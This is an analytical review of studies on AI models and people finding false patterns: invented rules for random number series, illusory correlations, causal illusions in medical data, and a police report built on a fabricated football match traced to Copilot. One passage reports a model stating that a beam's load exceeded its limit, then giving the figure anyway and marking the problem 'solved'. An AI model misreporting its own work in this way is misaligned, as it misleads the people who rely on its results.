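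One possible reason is that several of these techniques keep alternatives open, which helps when a model can submit several hypotheses but not when it must choose one. Zhong and colleagues found that some models explored many ideas but then gave a narrow final answer. The techniques do seem to have helped most models in the fields closest to the work they were designed for, a better result than Dhami and colleagues found for people. But their experiment measured correct answers, whereas a higher rating here means only that the judge liked the hypotheses more.

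This benchmark can't measure a false alarm rate either. Every case comes from a document with at least one expert hypothesis to extract, so there is always something to explain, and a model can't earn credit for recognizing that a set of computer logs shows only ordinary activity.

### Arguments about models in intelligence work

Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* that people can no longer keep up by hand with the relevant public material, which is spread over millions of web pages and posts in many languages. A model can translate this material, sort it and extract names, and it may notice a connection that a tired analyst would miss. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force unit, calls quick summaries of everything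 the agencies know about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore".

The same document raises, but does not answer, the question of how to verify that a model's work meets Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for American intelligence agencies. The standards the document names are objectivity, independence from political considerations, and traceability to the underlying sources. Tracing claims to their sources would expose an invented report, but not a false pattern drawn from real reports.

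The main argument against relying on models is that they can generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses, all in the same confident tone, and analysts have little time to reject them. Another is that readers may not be able to tell reliably from a fluent assessment how likely it is to be right. Both worries are plausible, but measuring them would require dossiers with no hidden plot, which the tests don't include.

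Few studies measure even simpler errors, such as hallucination. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, more than 20 of which named hallucination as a concern. Only one reported how often a complete system for open-source intelligence hallucinated when tested on such material. It found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

Test design also affects how capable the models look. Palmieri and colleagues cite one test in which GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 72% for human experts. In another, which followed analysts' real work from sorting reports to writing up a threat, no model produced acceptable reports or profiles of complex attackers.

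Palmieri and colleagues conclude that models should help collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for checking it. This is sensible, but sorting can also mislead. If a model picks five reports from a file of 30 because each mentions a van, every report the analyst receives will mention a van. The analyst won't see the other 25, which would show how weak the pattern is. Passing on a random sample of the rejected reports as well would be a simple precaution.

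Another safeguard is to make the reasoning visible. In *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes parts of an argument, and nothing enters the agreed version until a person accepts it. The system separates the evidence from the usually unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant. In the pump example, the three deliveries would be the evidence, and the rule would be that something that precedes several faults probably caused them. Most people would hesitate to accept that rule if they saw it written down. However, only four experts tried the system in the study, which examined how they worked with it and did not test whether it prevented errors.

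### The football match that never took place

Human reviewers can miss errors that take only a minute to check. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham had to decide whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police considered the match high-risk and recommended excluding them. On 24 October the force told the group in a written report that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place.

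The chief constable told MPs that the claim came from a Google search and that the force had not used AI. Someone in the force then told the chief inspector of constabulary that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable later apologised and confirmed that it was Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog said it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff over the ban (IOPC, 2026).

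The match was a fabricated fact, not a spurious pattern. The report that contained it came eight days after the group decided to exclude the fans, so it is unclear whether the error influenced that decision. But the group intended to rely on the report when it considered the question afresh.

Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report, and all seven made the Maccabi fans, or the disorder around their match in Amsterdam in November 2024, look worse. The report described fans throwing members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also described a single reported assault on a taxi driver as "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers". Maccabi fans did take part in significant disorder in Amsterdam, but Cooke found that the force had overstated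 their share of it and that confirmation bias had influenced its assessment.

Together, these claims supported the conclusion that Maccabi fans posed a special danger to local Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found no evidence for it. It is uncertain how much of the error came from a model. Cooke describes exaggerations and a confusion of several sources, while the committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query.

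The most senior level of the force approved the report, but some of its contents had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing it. Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have found the invented match. Testing the claim about the fans required going back to the Dutch reports, counting the incidents, and establishing who had attacked whom, which reviewers are unlikely to do if they don't look up a football result.

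## Number series generated at random

Numbers with no rule are easy to produce by drawing them at random, whereas a convincing dossier with no plot is hard to write. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave five models random series and asked them to explain the regularity. On average, the models answered that a random series was random only 13% of the time. When a second prompt allowed that answer, the figure rose to 76%. Because the series and the models stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of a no-pattern option much better than the field cases do.

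The title comes from Francis Bacon, who in 1620 described the human habit of supposing that the world is more orderly than it is.

The experiment used 724 series of whole numbers. Of these, 262 followed an exact rule. Some were arithmetic (8, 9, 10, 11, 12), some were geometric, and in others the gaps grew by a fixed amount (4, 7, 11, 16, 22). Another 262 were of the same three types but had one number that was off by one. The remaining 200 were random. In 100 of them, the numbers were drawn freely from 1 to 99, and in the other 100, each number was larger than the last.

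The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each received five numbers from a series and had to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. The judge, also o3, graded all 3,620 answers. It accepted any rule that didn't contradict the five numbers. It also accepted the answer that the series was random, unless the series followed an exact rule.

All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. Their average success rate on the freely drawn series was 26.8%, ranging from zero for Llama to 52% for o3. One of the random series was 54, 74, 24, 5, 23. According to o3, each number comes from reversing the digits of the previous one and then alternately adding and subtracting 29.

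| Number | Digits reversed | Next number by o3's rule | Actual next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 45 | 45 + 29 = 74 | 74 |
| 74 | 47 | 47 − 29 = 18 | 24 |
| 24 | 42 | 42 + 29 = 71 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 − 29 = −24 | 23 |

The rule works once and then fails three times. Both o3 and o4-mini also proposed explanations based on atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes, which didn't fit their series either.

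### Some rule always fits five numbers

A model that wanted to give a true answer could always have found one, because some rule fits any five numbers. To find one for o3's series, write down the gaps between the numbers, then the gaps between those gaps, and continue until only one number is left:

54, 74, 24, 5, 23

20, −50, −19, 18

−70, 31, 37

101, 6

−95

If the last line stays at −95, working back up the lines reproduces all five numbers. This is the same as fitting a fourth-degree polynomial, a formula with powers of the position up to the fourth. Its five adjustable coefficients let it fit any five numbers. It is useless for prediction and gives −11 as the sixth number, although every number in the series was drawn from 1 to 99.

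A model therefore failed when it stated a rule that contradicted the numbers it was given, not when it called a random series regular.

In a small trial before the main experiment, o3 explained the random series 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 using the digits of 85. The largest number that divides both 8 and 5 is 1, and the difference between them is 3. That 3 becomes the first digit of the next two-digit number, 34. To get the second digit, o3 added 8 and 5 to make 13, then added 1 and 3 to make 4. The largest number that divides both 3 and 4 is 1 again. Every step is correct, and Ishikawa and colleagues marked the rule as acceptable.

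When models synthesize documents, a rule like this is more worrying than the one about reversed digits. Anyone who checks the reversed digits will find the error by the second step, whereas checking a rule like this only makes it look better. It is like noticing the rented vans after reading all the reports. The success rate counts such a rule as a success, so a better estimate of the false alarm rate is the share of random series for which a model gave any rule. With the first prompt, that share was 87% on average, and even o3 gave a rule for 72% of the series.

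### Permission to answer "random"

The second prompt made the same request but allowed the model to answer that the series was random if it found "no significant regularity". The table shows the results for the 100 freely drawn series. In the remaining cases, the model gave a rule that o3 accepted.

| Model | "Random", first prompt | False rule, first prompt | "Random", second prompt | False rule, second prompt |
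|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 92 | 83 | 17 |
| o3 | 28 | 48 | 87 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 57 | 93 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 69 | 30 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 14 |

Allowing the models to answer "random" cut false rules from an average of 74% to 10% in four of them, but Gemini gave as many false rules as before. Its additional "random" answers seem to have replaced rules that fitted rather than rules that didn't. Someone who tested the option only on o4-mini would have wrongly expected it to reduce Gemini's false rules too.

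Average success on the series with exact rules stayed the same or rose slightly when models were allowed to call a series random. The series with one wrong number are a harder test and closer to real documents, in which patterns usually have exceptions. With the first prompt, no model ever called one of these random. With the second, o4-mini did so for 59% of the series with growing gaps and 31% of the nearly arithmetic ones. Ishikawa and colleagues count these answers as successes, but someone looking for weak signals would call many of them misses.

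The grading of these series was also harsh on answers that were nearly right. For 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered that each number is eight more than the one before. The answer failed because that rule would make the last number 33. But it left out only one exception, and it describes the series better than "random" would. The low success rates on these series, between 34% and 42% on average with the first prompt, are therefore weak evidence that models report patterns where none exist.

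### How much of the error comes from the question

The first prompt's request to explain "the regularity" implied that there was one. Four models gave fewer false rules when the prompt allowed them to find no regularity, and the size of the change suggests that the original wording caused most of their false rules. It may also have caused some of the rest, because the second prompt still included a request to explain the regularity before allowing the model to find none. Neither prompt was a neutral question about whether the series followed a rule.

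Models make more errors on factual questions that carry stronger presuppositions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the request demanded such an article. The request "Write up the themes linking these files, with supporting quotations" is similar because it presupposes that the themes exist and asks for evidence of them.

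But the presupposition can't explain why a model chose a false rule when true ones were available. Part of the explanation is carelessness. GPT-4.1 failed on 64% of the series that had a pattern to find, in which the gaps grew by a fixed amount. It explained 9, 14, 23, 36, 53 as adding consecutive prime numbers, although the second gap is 9, which isn't prime. Its false rules for random series may therefore just be its usual poor arithmetic. That explanation doesn't fit the three reasoning models, which got at least 99% of the series with growing gaps right.

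Ishikawa's models may have failed to test their ideas properly. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a hidden rule for sets of three numbers by proposing new sets and learning whether each one obeyed it. The models mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess, which is a poor way to discover that a guess is too narrow. Prompts borrowed from psychology, such as one asking for a set opposite in some respect to the last, raised the average success rate of six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. Ishikawa's models had an easier task because they already had all the numbers needed to refute a bad rule.

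Inviting a model to reject the premise can also lead it to reject true premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that caught more false assumptions in questions also rejected more true ones. In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false assumptions but also 24% of true ones. They estimate that about 13% of real questions contain a false assumption. If 13 of every 100 assumptions were false, Gemini would reject about 12 of those and 21 of the 87 true ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

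Wang and colleagues trace the problem to models rejecting whatever they can't verify. That may be why letting models answer that there was no pattern led them to miss so few real rules in the number series, where they can check a rule with a little arithmetic. A theme across 200 interviews is harder to confirm, so a no-pattern option would probably make models miss more real findings there.

### A grader that knew the answer

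When o3 graded its own 100 answers for the random series, it rejected 48. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 gave rules it could itself recognize as wrong. However, the grading prompt told o3 how each series had been generated, which gave it a good reason to doubt any rule for a random one. Checking a finished rule is also easier than finding one. The result shows that o3 could reject these rules in a separate request, but not that it had recognized the error when it answered.

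In the trial, o3's verdict on whether an answer was acceptable matched the researchers' in 20 of 21 cases. In the other case, it wrongly rejected a rule that fit a random series, so the published share of false rules may be slightly too high. An error of that size wouldn't change the comparison between prompts. The one-sentence limit matters more, because it left little room for an answer such as "the first three numbers rise by eight, but I can't explain the others".

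All five models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. The same group's later benchmark, *HYDRA* (Ishikawa, Ohba and colleagues, 2026), requires models to form hypotheses about realistic situations and propose ways to check them. Six newer models succeeded 74% to 90% of the time, but *HYDRA* measures abilities too different to show whether these models would still invent rules for random numbers.

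The closest evidence on current models comes from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked 12 models for calculations about steel beams and spinning disks. Some designs were impossible because the load would have collapsed the beam or the speed would have burst the disk. The models could answer "cannot solve", but the main prompt didn't warn them that they might need to. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected any of the 70 possible designs.

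Slightly older models did far worse. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, although it could calculate the collapse load almost perfectly when asked only for that. In one reply it stated that the load exceeded the limit, then supplied the requested figure anyway and marked the problem "solved". On a new set of designs, Opus 5 rejected every impossible one when asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, including those it accepted when asked for a full answer. Changing the instruction about when to decline helped on the original beams but not consistently on the new designs.

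This suggests that after a model reports a pattern, it helps to ask separately whether the pattern holds for every item cited. That question would probably have caught the rule about reversed digits, but not the rule for 85, 1, 3, 34, 1, which does hold. The newest models' near-perfect scores on the engineering problems may not carry over to collections of documents, because the engineering problems have an exact limit that a model can calculate and collections of documents don't.

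### Meaning recovered from nonsense

A readiness to find structure also makes language models useful. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary texts with invented ones and asked models to translate the result into English. "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given the rest of the scene, which was equally garbled, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair".

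Some of the texts were too recent to be in any model's training data. One was a sports article published on the day of the test, about an American football player with "88 receptions for 884 yards". The garbled version kept the numbers but replaced the nouns, giving "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the phrase exactly and worked out that a team was offering the player a one-year deal for $12 million.

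The translations were less reliable on details. Gemini named the wrong teams and turned the player's years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth", which reverses the writer's point. In a passage about American law, labels on hearing aids became labels on cigarettes. OpenAI's o3 turned a question about whether a Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw into one about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers left the word "Netherlands" in the text, o3 got much closer, though it still turned the bacon into smoked beef.

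Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas are right that this is more than mimicry. Word order, endings, repeated words and the surviving numbers together rule out most meanings, much as several weak signals can point to one explanation. But where there were too few clues, the models filled in typical details, which are hard to spot as inventions. For example, cigarettes are a more obvious subject for a dispute about warning labels than hearing aids are.

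Every text in these examples had an original to recover, so they show successful recoveries but can't show a false alarm rate. Measuring that rate would require a test, missing here, that uses invented words in an order that never came from a real text. One prompt asked for a translation "as best as you can" and required every word of the answer to be English, which left the model no way to reply that the passage means nothing.

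## Psychological tests of false association and false cause

Many of the patterns people look for in documents are associations, meaning that one thing is more common when another is present than when it is absent. A manager may want to know whether one supplier behaves better than another, or a doctor whether patients who took a drug recovered more often. Psychologists have tested people for decades on material that contains no association, and researchers have recently given language models the same kind of test. Models often report associations anyway, although the scoring also counts some sensible answers as mistakes.

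Psychologists use the term "illusory correlation" for an association that someone sees in material that doesn't contain it. *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (Costello and Watts, 2019) describes a 1967 study in which diagnosticians looked at patients' drawings, each paired with a diagnosis. The diagnosticians reported links that were not in the set, such as one between the shape of a drawn head and worries about intelligence, presumably because they expected to find them.

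In 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford invented two groups of people so that participants would have no prior expectations about them. Participants read 26 statements about members of the larger group (18 describing good behaviour, eight bad) and 13 about the smaller group (nine good, four bad). Good acts made up 69% of the statements about each group, but participants estimated 66% for the larger group and 56% for the smaller. In a second experiment, where good acts were rarer than bad ones, participants linked good acts to the smaller group, so hostility to minorities can't explain the result.

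### Two groups of animals

Mai and colleagues reused these counts in statements about woodland animals. In one, Jasper the squirrel shares his winter nuts with an elderly turtle, and in another, Frankie the crow caws loudly on a crowded branch. After reading all 39 statements, participants chose which group they would want a teammate from. An investment task worked the same way, with 16 positive and eight negative statements about one company and eight positive and four negative about another. About 100 people did each task, and nine models did each one 100 times. The newest model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which stronger models have since replaced.

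Nobody can observe how strong a relation seems to a participant, so Mai and colleagues measured their score, perceived strength minus supported strength, indirectly:

D = 1/2 − (share of answers choosing the group with fewer statements)

They treated an even split as neutral because the two groups are equally good. A third task was to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two events were to be connected. For that task, D is the average rating minus 4.

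| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Average rating of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

The effect doesn't work the same way in every task. People split almost evenly over the animals and leaned slightly towards the company with more statements. GPT-5.2 strongly preferred the larger community but showed no clear preference between the companies. Google's small Gemma 2 model chose the smaller company 66% of the time.

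The shares measure how consistently a model chooses one group, not how strongly it prefers that group. A hundred answers from one model repeatedly sample the same preference, unlike answers from a hundred people with different preferences. A respondent who always acted on a very slight preference for the larger group would get the highest possible score of 0.5.

### Whether the larger group is the better choice

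Such a person could be reasoning correctly. The teammate will be an animal from the group, so the question concerns how the group behaves in general, and the statements are only a sample. Suppose that before reading them, the chooser considers every possible rate of good acts equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k good acts out of N, the best estimate of the group's true rate is then

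(k + 1) / (N + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it amounts to adding one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to the list. For the two communities it gives

Larger group: 19/28 ≈ 0.679

Smaller group: 10/15 ≈ 0.667

The imaginary acts pull both estimates towards one half, and they pull the smaller group's estimate further because it has fewer real acts. The larger group is therefore the slightly better choice, with about a 52% chance of having the higher true rate. Costello and Watts use this argument to defend Hamilton and Gifford's participants. By the same reasoning, a perfect reasoner with a uniform prior would get the worst possible score in the animal task.

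Someone with a different prior, who expects animals in stories to behave well 80% of the time, would move the smaller group's estimate further towards 80% and so prefer that group. The evidence alone doesn't make an even split correct, and the prompt told participants that there was "no right or wrong answer".

Still, the rule predicts a difference of about one percentage point between the groups, but Hamilton and Gifford's participants showed a difference of ten. Costello and Watts suggest that people forget some statements at random, which leaves them with even smaller samples. This explanation is weaker for a language model, which has all 39 statements in its prompt.

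Mai and colleagues ran three controls on four of the models. In the first, both communities had 13 statements and the same share of good acts. GPT-5.2 then chose the formerly smaller group 41% of the time, up from 12%, so the difference in the number of statements accounts for about three-quarters of its original departure from an even split. Its choice between the companies stayed at 43%, which suggests that the number of statements had no effect there.

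The second control gave the larger community a slightly lower rate of good acts, with 16 good and eight bad against nine and four. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller, better-behaved group only 31% of the time. Across the four models and two tasks, seven of the eight results significantly favoured the larger group. With a uniform prior, the estimates are 17/26 (0.654) for the larger group and 10/15 (0.667) for the smaller, so Laplace's rule would choose the smaller one. This looks like a good answer to the Bayesian defence, but it rules out only a weak prior. Someone more firmly convinced that groups behave well about half the time might add three imaginary acts of each kind:

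Larger group: 19/30 ≈ 0.633

Smaller group: 12/19 ≈ 0.632

The larger group is ahead again. For the companies, where the counts were 14 and eight for one and eight and four for the other, adding five imaginary statements of each kind is enough to put the company with more statements ahead. The firmer the prior, the more the choice depends on the surplus of good acts over bad, which was eight for the larger community and five for the smaller.

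A better control would give the larger group no greater surplus of good acts over bad. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) discusses an example in which 12 of the larger group's 18 acts are good, as are all six of the smaller group's. Both groups have a surplus of six, and no prior centred on one half, however firm, would justify rating the larger group higher. According to Bott, people in experiments where the smaller group behaves better have still rated the larger group higher, so the Bayesian defence can't explain all of people's ratings.

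Bott argues that when most acts came from the larger group and most acts were good, people infer from these totals that the larger group is linked with good acts. In Bott's example, seven tables of counts would fit the totals, and five of them link the larger group with good acts, so this is a fair guess for someone who remembers only the totals. A model merging summaries could also have only totals to work from. If one summary reports that most complaints came from the north, and another that most complaints concerned delays, the model may well write that delays are a northern problem.

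Mai and colleagues' third control provides the best evidence that GPT-5.2 makes a real error. Both communities had 13 statements, but one had nine good acts and the other had seven. GPT-5.2 chose the worse group 29% of the time, so a gap of 15 percentage points in behaviour had no clearly greater effect than doubling the number of statements. In a Bayesian calculation, the two effects would be equal only if the prior belief were as strong as having already seen about 50 good and 50 bad acts, which is oddly strong for unfamiliar animals. GPT-5.2 does seem to treat more evidence as better evidence, although shares of choices are a rough guide to the size of a preference.

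None of these tests let a model answer that the groups were equally good. Mai and colleagues excluded answers that made no choice or gave no number, under a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule removed at most ten answers from any model in any task. If GPT-5's six excluded answers on the companies counted as half a vote for each company, its share for the smaller company would rise only from 9% to 11%. The bigger problem is that the prompts demanded a choice, when the most accurate summary of the statements is that the two groups behave equally well. The rule would have excluded that answer.

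### The lost promotion and the bed and breakfast

The third task consisted of two short stories. In one, your boss and a coworker exchange many more emails than usual the day before you learn that you haven't been promoted. In the other, the families of three rival construction company owners all stay at your spouse's bed and breakfast. Their companies then raise prices sharply, and your shares in one of them do well. Participants rated how likely it was that the coworker, or the visits, had something to do with the outcome, on a scale where 4 was labeled "uncertain" and 6 was labeled "very likely".

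GPT-5.2's average rating of 6.24 was well above people's 4.34. Its ratings did change with the evidence. The average fell to 2.55 when the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits. It rose to 6.98 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the committee and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay. The average for the ambiguous stories was worryingly close to the average for the stories with proof, and it was still 6.17 after Mai and colleagues added eight more stories.

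The right answer may not be 4. It falls between "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so it means roughly even odds, and nothing in the stories makes a coincidence exactly as likely as a connection. Rivals meeting and then all raising their prices is a classic sign of price fixing, and a reader who knows this could reasonably answer 5 or 6. The emails could be about almost anything, so a sceptic might answer 2. The eight extra stories don't settle the question, because each describes a suspicious contact shortly before a decision.

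Compared with people, GPT-5.2 rated the contacts in these stories as more likely to matter. If a model rated most such contacts in an intelligence file as very likely to matter, its account of the plot would include many irrelevant reports. Researchers could measure how often the model was wrong by writing many such stories and deciding beforehand, with known odds, whether the coworker had interfered. They could then check each "very likely" rating against that decision.

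### Step-by-step reasoning and steering

Asking the models to think step by step narrowed the gap between models and people from 31 percentage points to 20 for the communities and from nine to six for the companies. In the stories, it lowered the models' average rating from 24% to 11% above the human average.

Three small open-weight models received a more explicit reminder to choose only by the proportion of positive statements, with an explanation that the totals were irrelevant. Under that instruction, a prior doesn't justify favouring one community. One model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then chose the smaller community 50% of the time, up from 28%, but Gemma's rate rose only from 11% to 24%. Gemma may have miscounted, or it may have recognized a tie and chosen the larger community, since the reminder didn't specify how to break ties.

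Mai and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity with and without the reminder. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. With the reminder, features for bad behaviour became 9% to 17% more active. In the conspiracy stories, features for analysis became more active and features for story details became less active. Mai and colleagues conclude that illusory patterns come partly from an overall impression of how often good things occur, and partly from attending to the story instead of analysing it.

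The wording of the reminders could explain much of this. The reminder for the animals mentions "harmful" and "careless" acts, and the one for the stories includes a request for alternative explanations and evidence for and against. Features that respond to such language would become more active whether or not the model reasoned differently. Mai and colleagues also tried a reminder of similar length on another subject. It had smaller or inconsistent effects, but it also lacked those words.

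Steering avoids this problem because it does not change the prompt. Mai and colleagues took the ten features that had changed most and adjusted the model's activity in the same direction as those changes while it wrote its answer. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Adjustment | Chose smaller community | Average rating of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.94 |
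| Ten selected features | 35% | 4.48 |
| Ten random features | 29% | 5.31 |
| Selected features, reversed | 19% | 5.98 |

In the animal task, ten random features produced two-thirds of the effect, and with about 100 answers in each condition, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The selected features had more effect in the story task. But if those features controlled the illusion, reversing the adjustment should have made it worse. Instead, the reversal made 37 of the outputs unusable and otherwise changed almost nothing. Mai and colleagues don't report whether the steered models still gave high ratings to stories with direct evidence of a connection, which matters because a model that answered "uncertain" to everything would get a perfect score on the ambiguous stories and miss every real connection.

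### A medicine that makes no difference

The same arithmetic applies to treatments. Psychologists measure the contingency between a treatment and recovery as the difference between two proportions:

ΔP = (recovered with treatment / all treated) − (recovered without treatment / all untreated)

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a typical experiment in which participants see data on 120 patients, and the recovery rate is 80% both with and without a medicine. The difference in recovery rates, ΔP, is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, yet the average participant concludes that the medicine works. The paper notes that relabelling the table turns it into a study of stereotypes. For Hamilton and Gifford's groups, the difference is also zero (18/26 − 9/13).

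Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 medical cases of this kind. Each listed 20 to 100 patients, with whether they had taken the treatment and whether they had recovered. In the example they print, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did three of six untreated ones:

ΔP = 13/26 − 3/6 = 0

(The paper's summary of the same example gives 13 of 16 in each group, which also comes to zero.) The prompt cast the model as a doctor or medical researcher and told it to reply with only a number rating the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). The table shows the results over ten runs of each case.

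| Model | Average rating | Ratings of zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as an illusion of cause. By that standard, the false alarm rates range from about 80% to 100%. All three models they tested are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones.

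### Whether zero is the only defensible rating

Zero is the best single estimate of the difference in recovery rates, but 32 patients can't establish it precisely. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/26 + 0.5 × 0.5/6) ≈ 0.23,

so the treatment could easily raise the recovery rate by 20 percentage points or lower it by 20. The scale has no room for harm. If a careful reader averaged over the possible effects and counted every harmful one as zero, the rating would come to about nine points. That would count as an illusion under Carro and colleagues' rule, but it is still far below the models' averages.

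One-directional rating scales also inflate ratings in people. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, presented participants with a light and an electric shock that were unrelated. Some rated the relation on a scale from "no effect" to "definitely causes", and others on one that also extended to "definitely prevents". The illusion was much smaller on the second scale, but it did not disappear. When both the light and the shock were common, the average ratings were 57 on the first scale and 39 on the second. When each occurred half the time, they were 43 and 17.

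Ng and colleagues also note that people who answer at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average 50. Claude's and Gemini's averages are below that, so the averages alone don't show that either model believed in the treatments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may also avoid the ends of a scale. GPT-4o mini's average of 76 is harder to explain by random answering or by avoiding the ends of the scale.

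Prior knowledge of real drugs can't explain the results, because the models rated invented medicines slightly higher, if anything. Some of the cases did involve real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and a doctor would be foolish to give up on paracetamol because of 32 patients. The ratings may instead reflect a more general expectation that a medicine in a trial does something. People showed this expectation in *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task* (Lee, Chow and colleagues, 2023), which asked participants to spread 20 balls over five possible effects, from strong prevention to strong causation. Before seeing any data, participants put the most balls on the two causal options. After 48 observations with no contingency, they put the most on "no effect". A single rating would have hidden much of that change. The same method would show whether a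 model's answer of 50 reflects a moderate effect or uncertainty.

The causal illusion also depends on how many patients people expect to recover without treatment. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, first trained people to expect the outcome to be either common or rare. Those who expected it to be rare developed a stronger illusion. Carro and colleagues' prompts describe a "crisis" caused by a rare disease, which may suggest that few patients recover without help. With only six untreated patients to correct that expectation, 13 recoveries among the treated could look impressive.

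Finally, equal recovery rates don't prove that a medicine is useless. Doctors often give an experimental drug to the sickest patients, and if those patients recover as often as the others, the drug may be working. The lists don't record how ill anyone was, so the most accurate reply would be that they show no benefit but can't settle whether the drug works, which a single number can't express.

Carro and colleagues didn't include any treatments that worked, so their results can't show whether the models would have rated those higher. They also can't show whether the models miscounted the patients or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct count. In the experiment with equal numbers of each kind of trial, Ng and colleagues' participants estimated 53 shocks per 100 observations with the light on and 47 with it off. Both are close to the true 50, but participants still tended to conclude that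 the light caused the shocks. Asking a model for the two recovery rates before asking for its verdict would show which error it had made.

### Headlines about meaningless correlations

One test in an earlier paper with the same title does not use the rating scale. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave the same three models 1,000 research abstracts that reported spurious correlations and asked for a news headline for each. Reviewers then judged whether each headline claimed a cause, as in "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast".

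When the models wrote as journalists, 17.5% of Claude's headlines claimed a cause, compared with 28.9% of Gemini's and 35.4% of GPT-4o mini's. These figures include tentative claims with words such as "might". An earlier study found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people, though those covered different research. The models' rates are far below the 80% to 100% on the medical cases, probably in part because a headline can just say that two things are linked.

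Some abstracts included a warning that correlation does not imply causation. Claude wrote fewer causal headlines for these than for abstracts with causal language. GPT-4o mini wrote slightly more, so a caveat in the source document does not guarantee that a model's summary will reflect it.

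## Naming random gene sets and features of untrained networks

In the psychological tests, the prompt named the two things that might be related, such as a medicine and recovery. Finding a theme is harder because the model has to work out for itself what a set of items has in common. Researchers have tested this on lists of genes drawn at random and on features of neural networks that had never been trained. Some models confidently named functions for the random genes. Many of the labels for the untrained networks' features described something real, but a reader might draw the wrong conclusion from them.

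### Genes with nothing in common

Biology experiments often produce a list of genes, such as 40 genes that a drug made more active, and the researcher wants to know what those genes do together. The usual method, enrichment analysis, compares the list with a database such as the Gene Ontology, in which curators record the genes that take part in thousands of biological processes. If the list contains more genes from one process than chance would explain, the software reports that process. A language model can instead propose a name for the genes' shared function without using the database.

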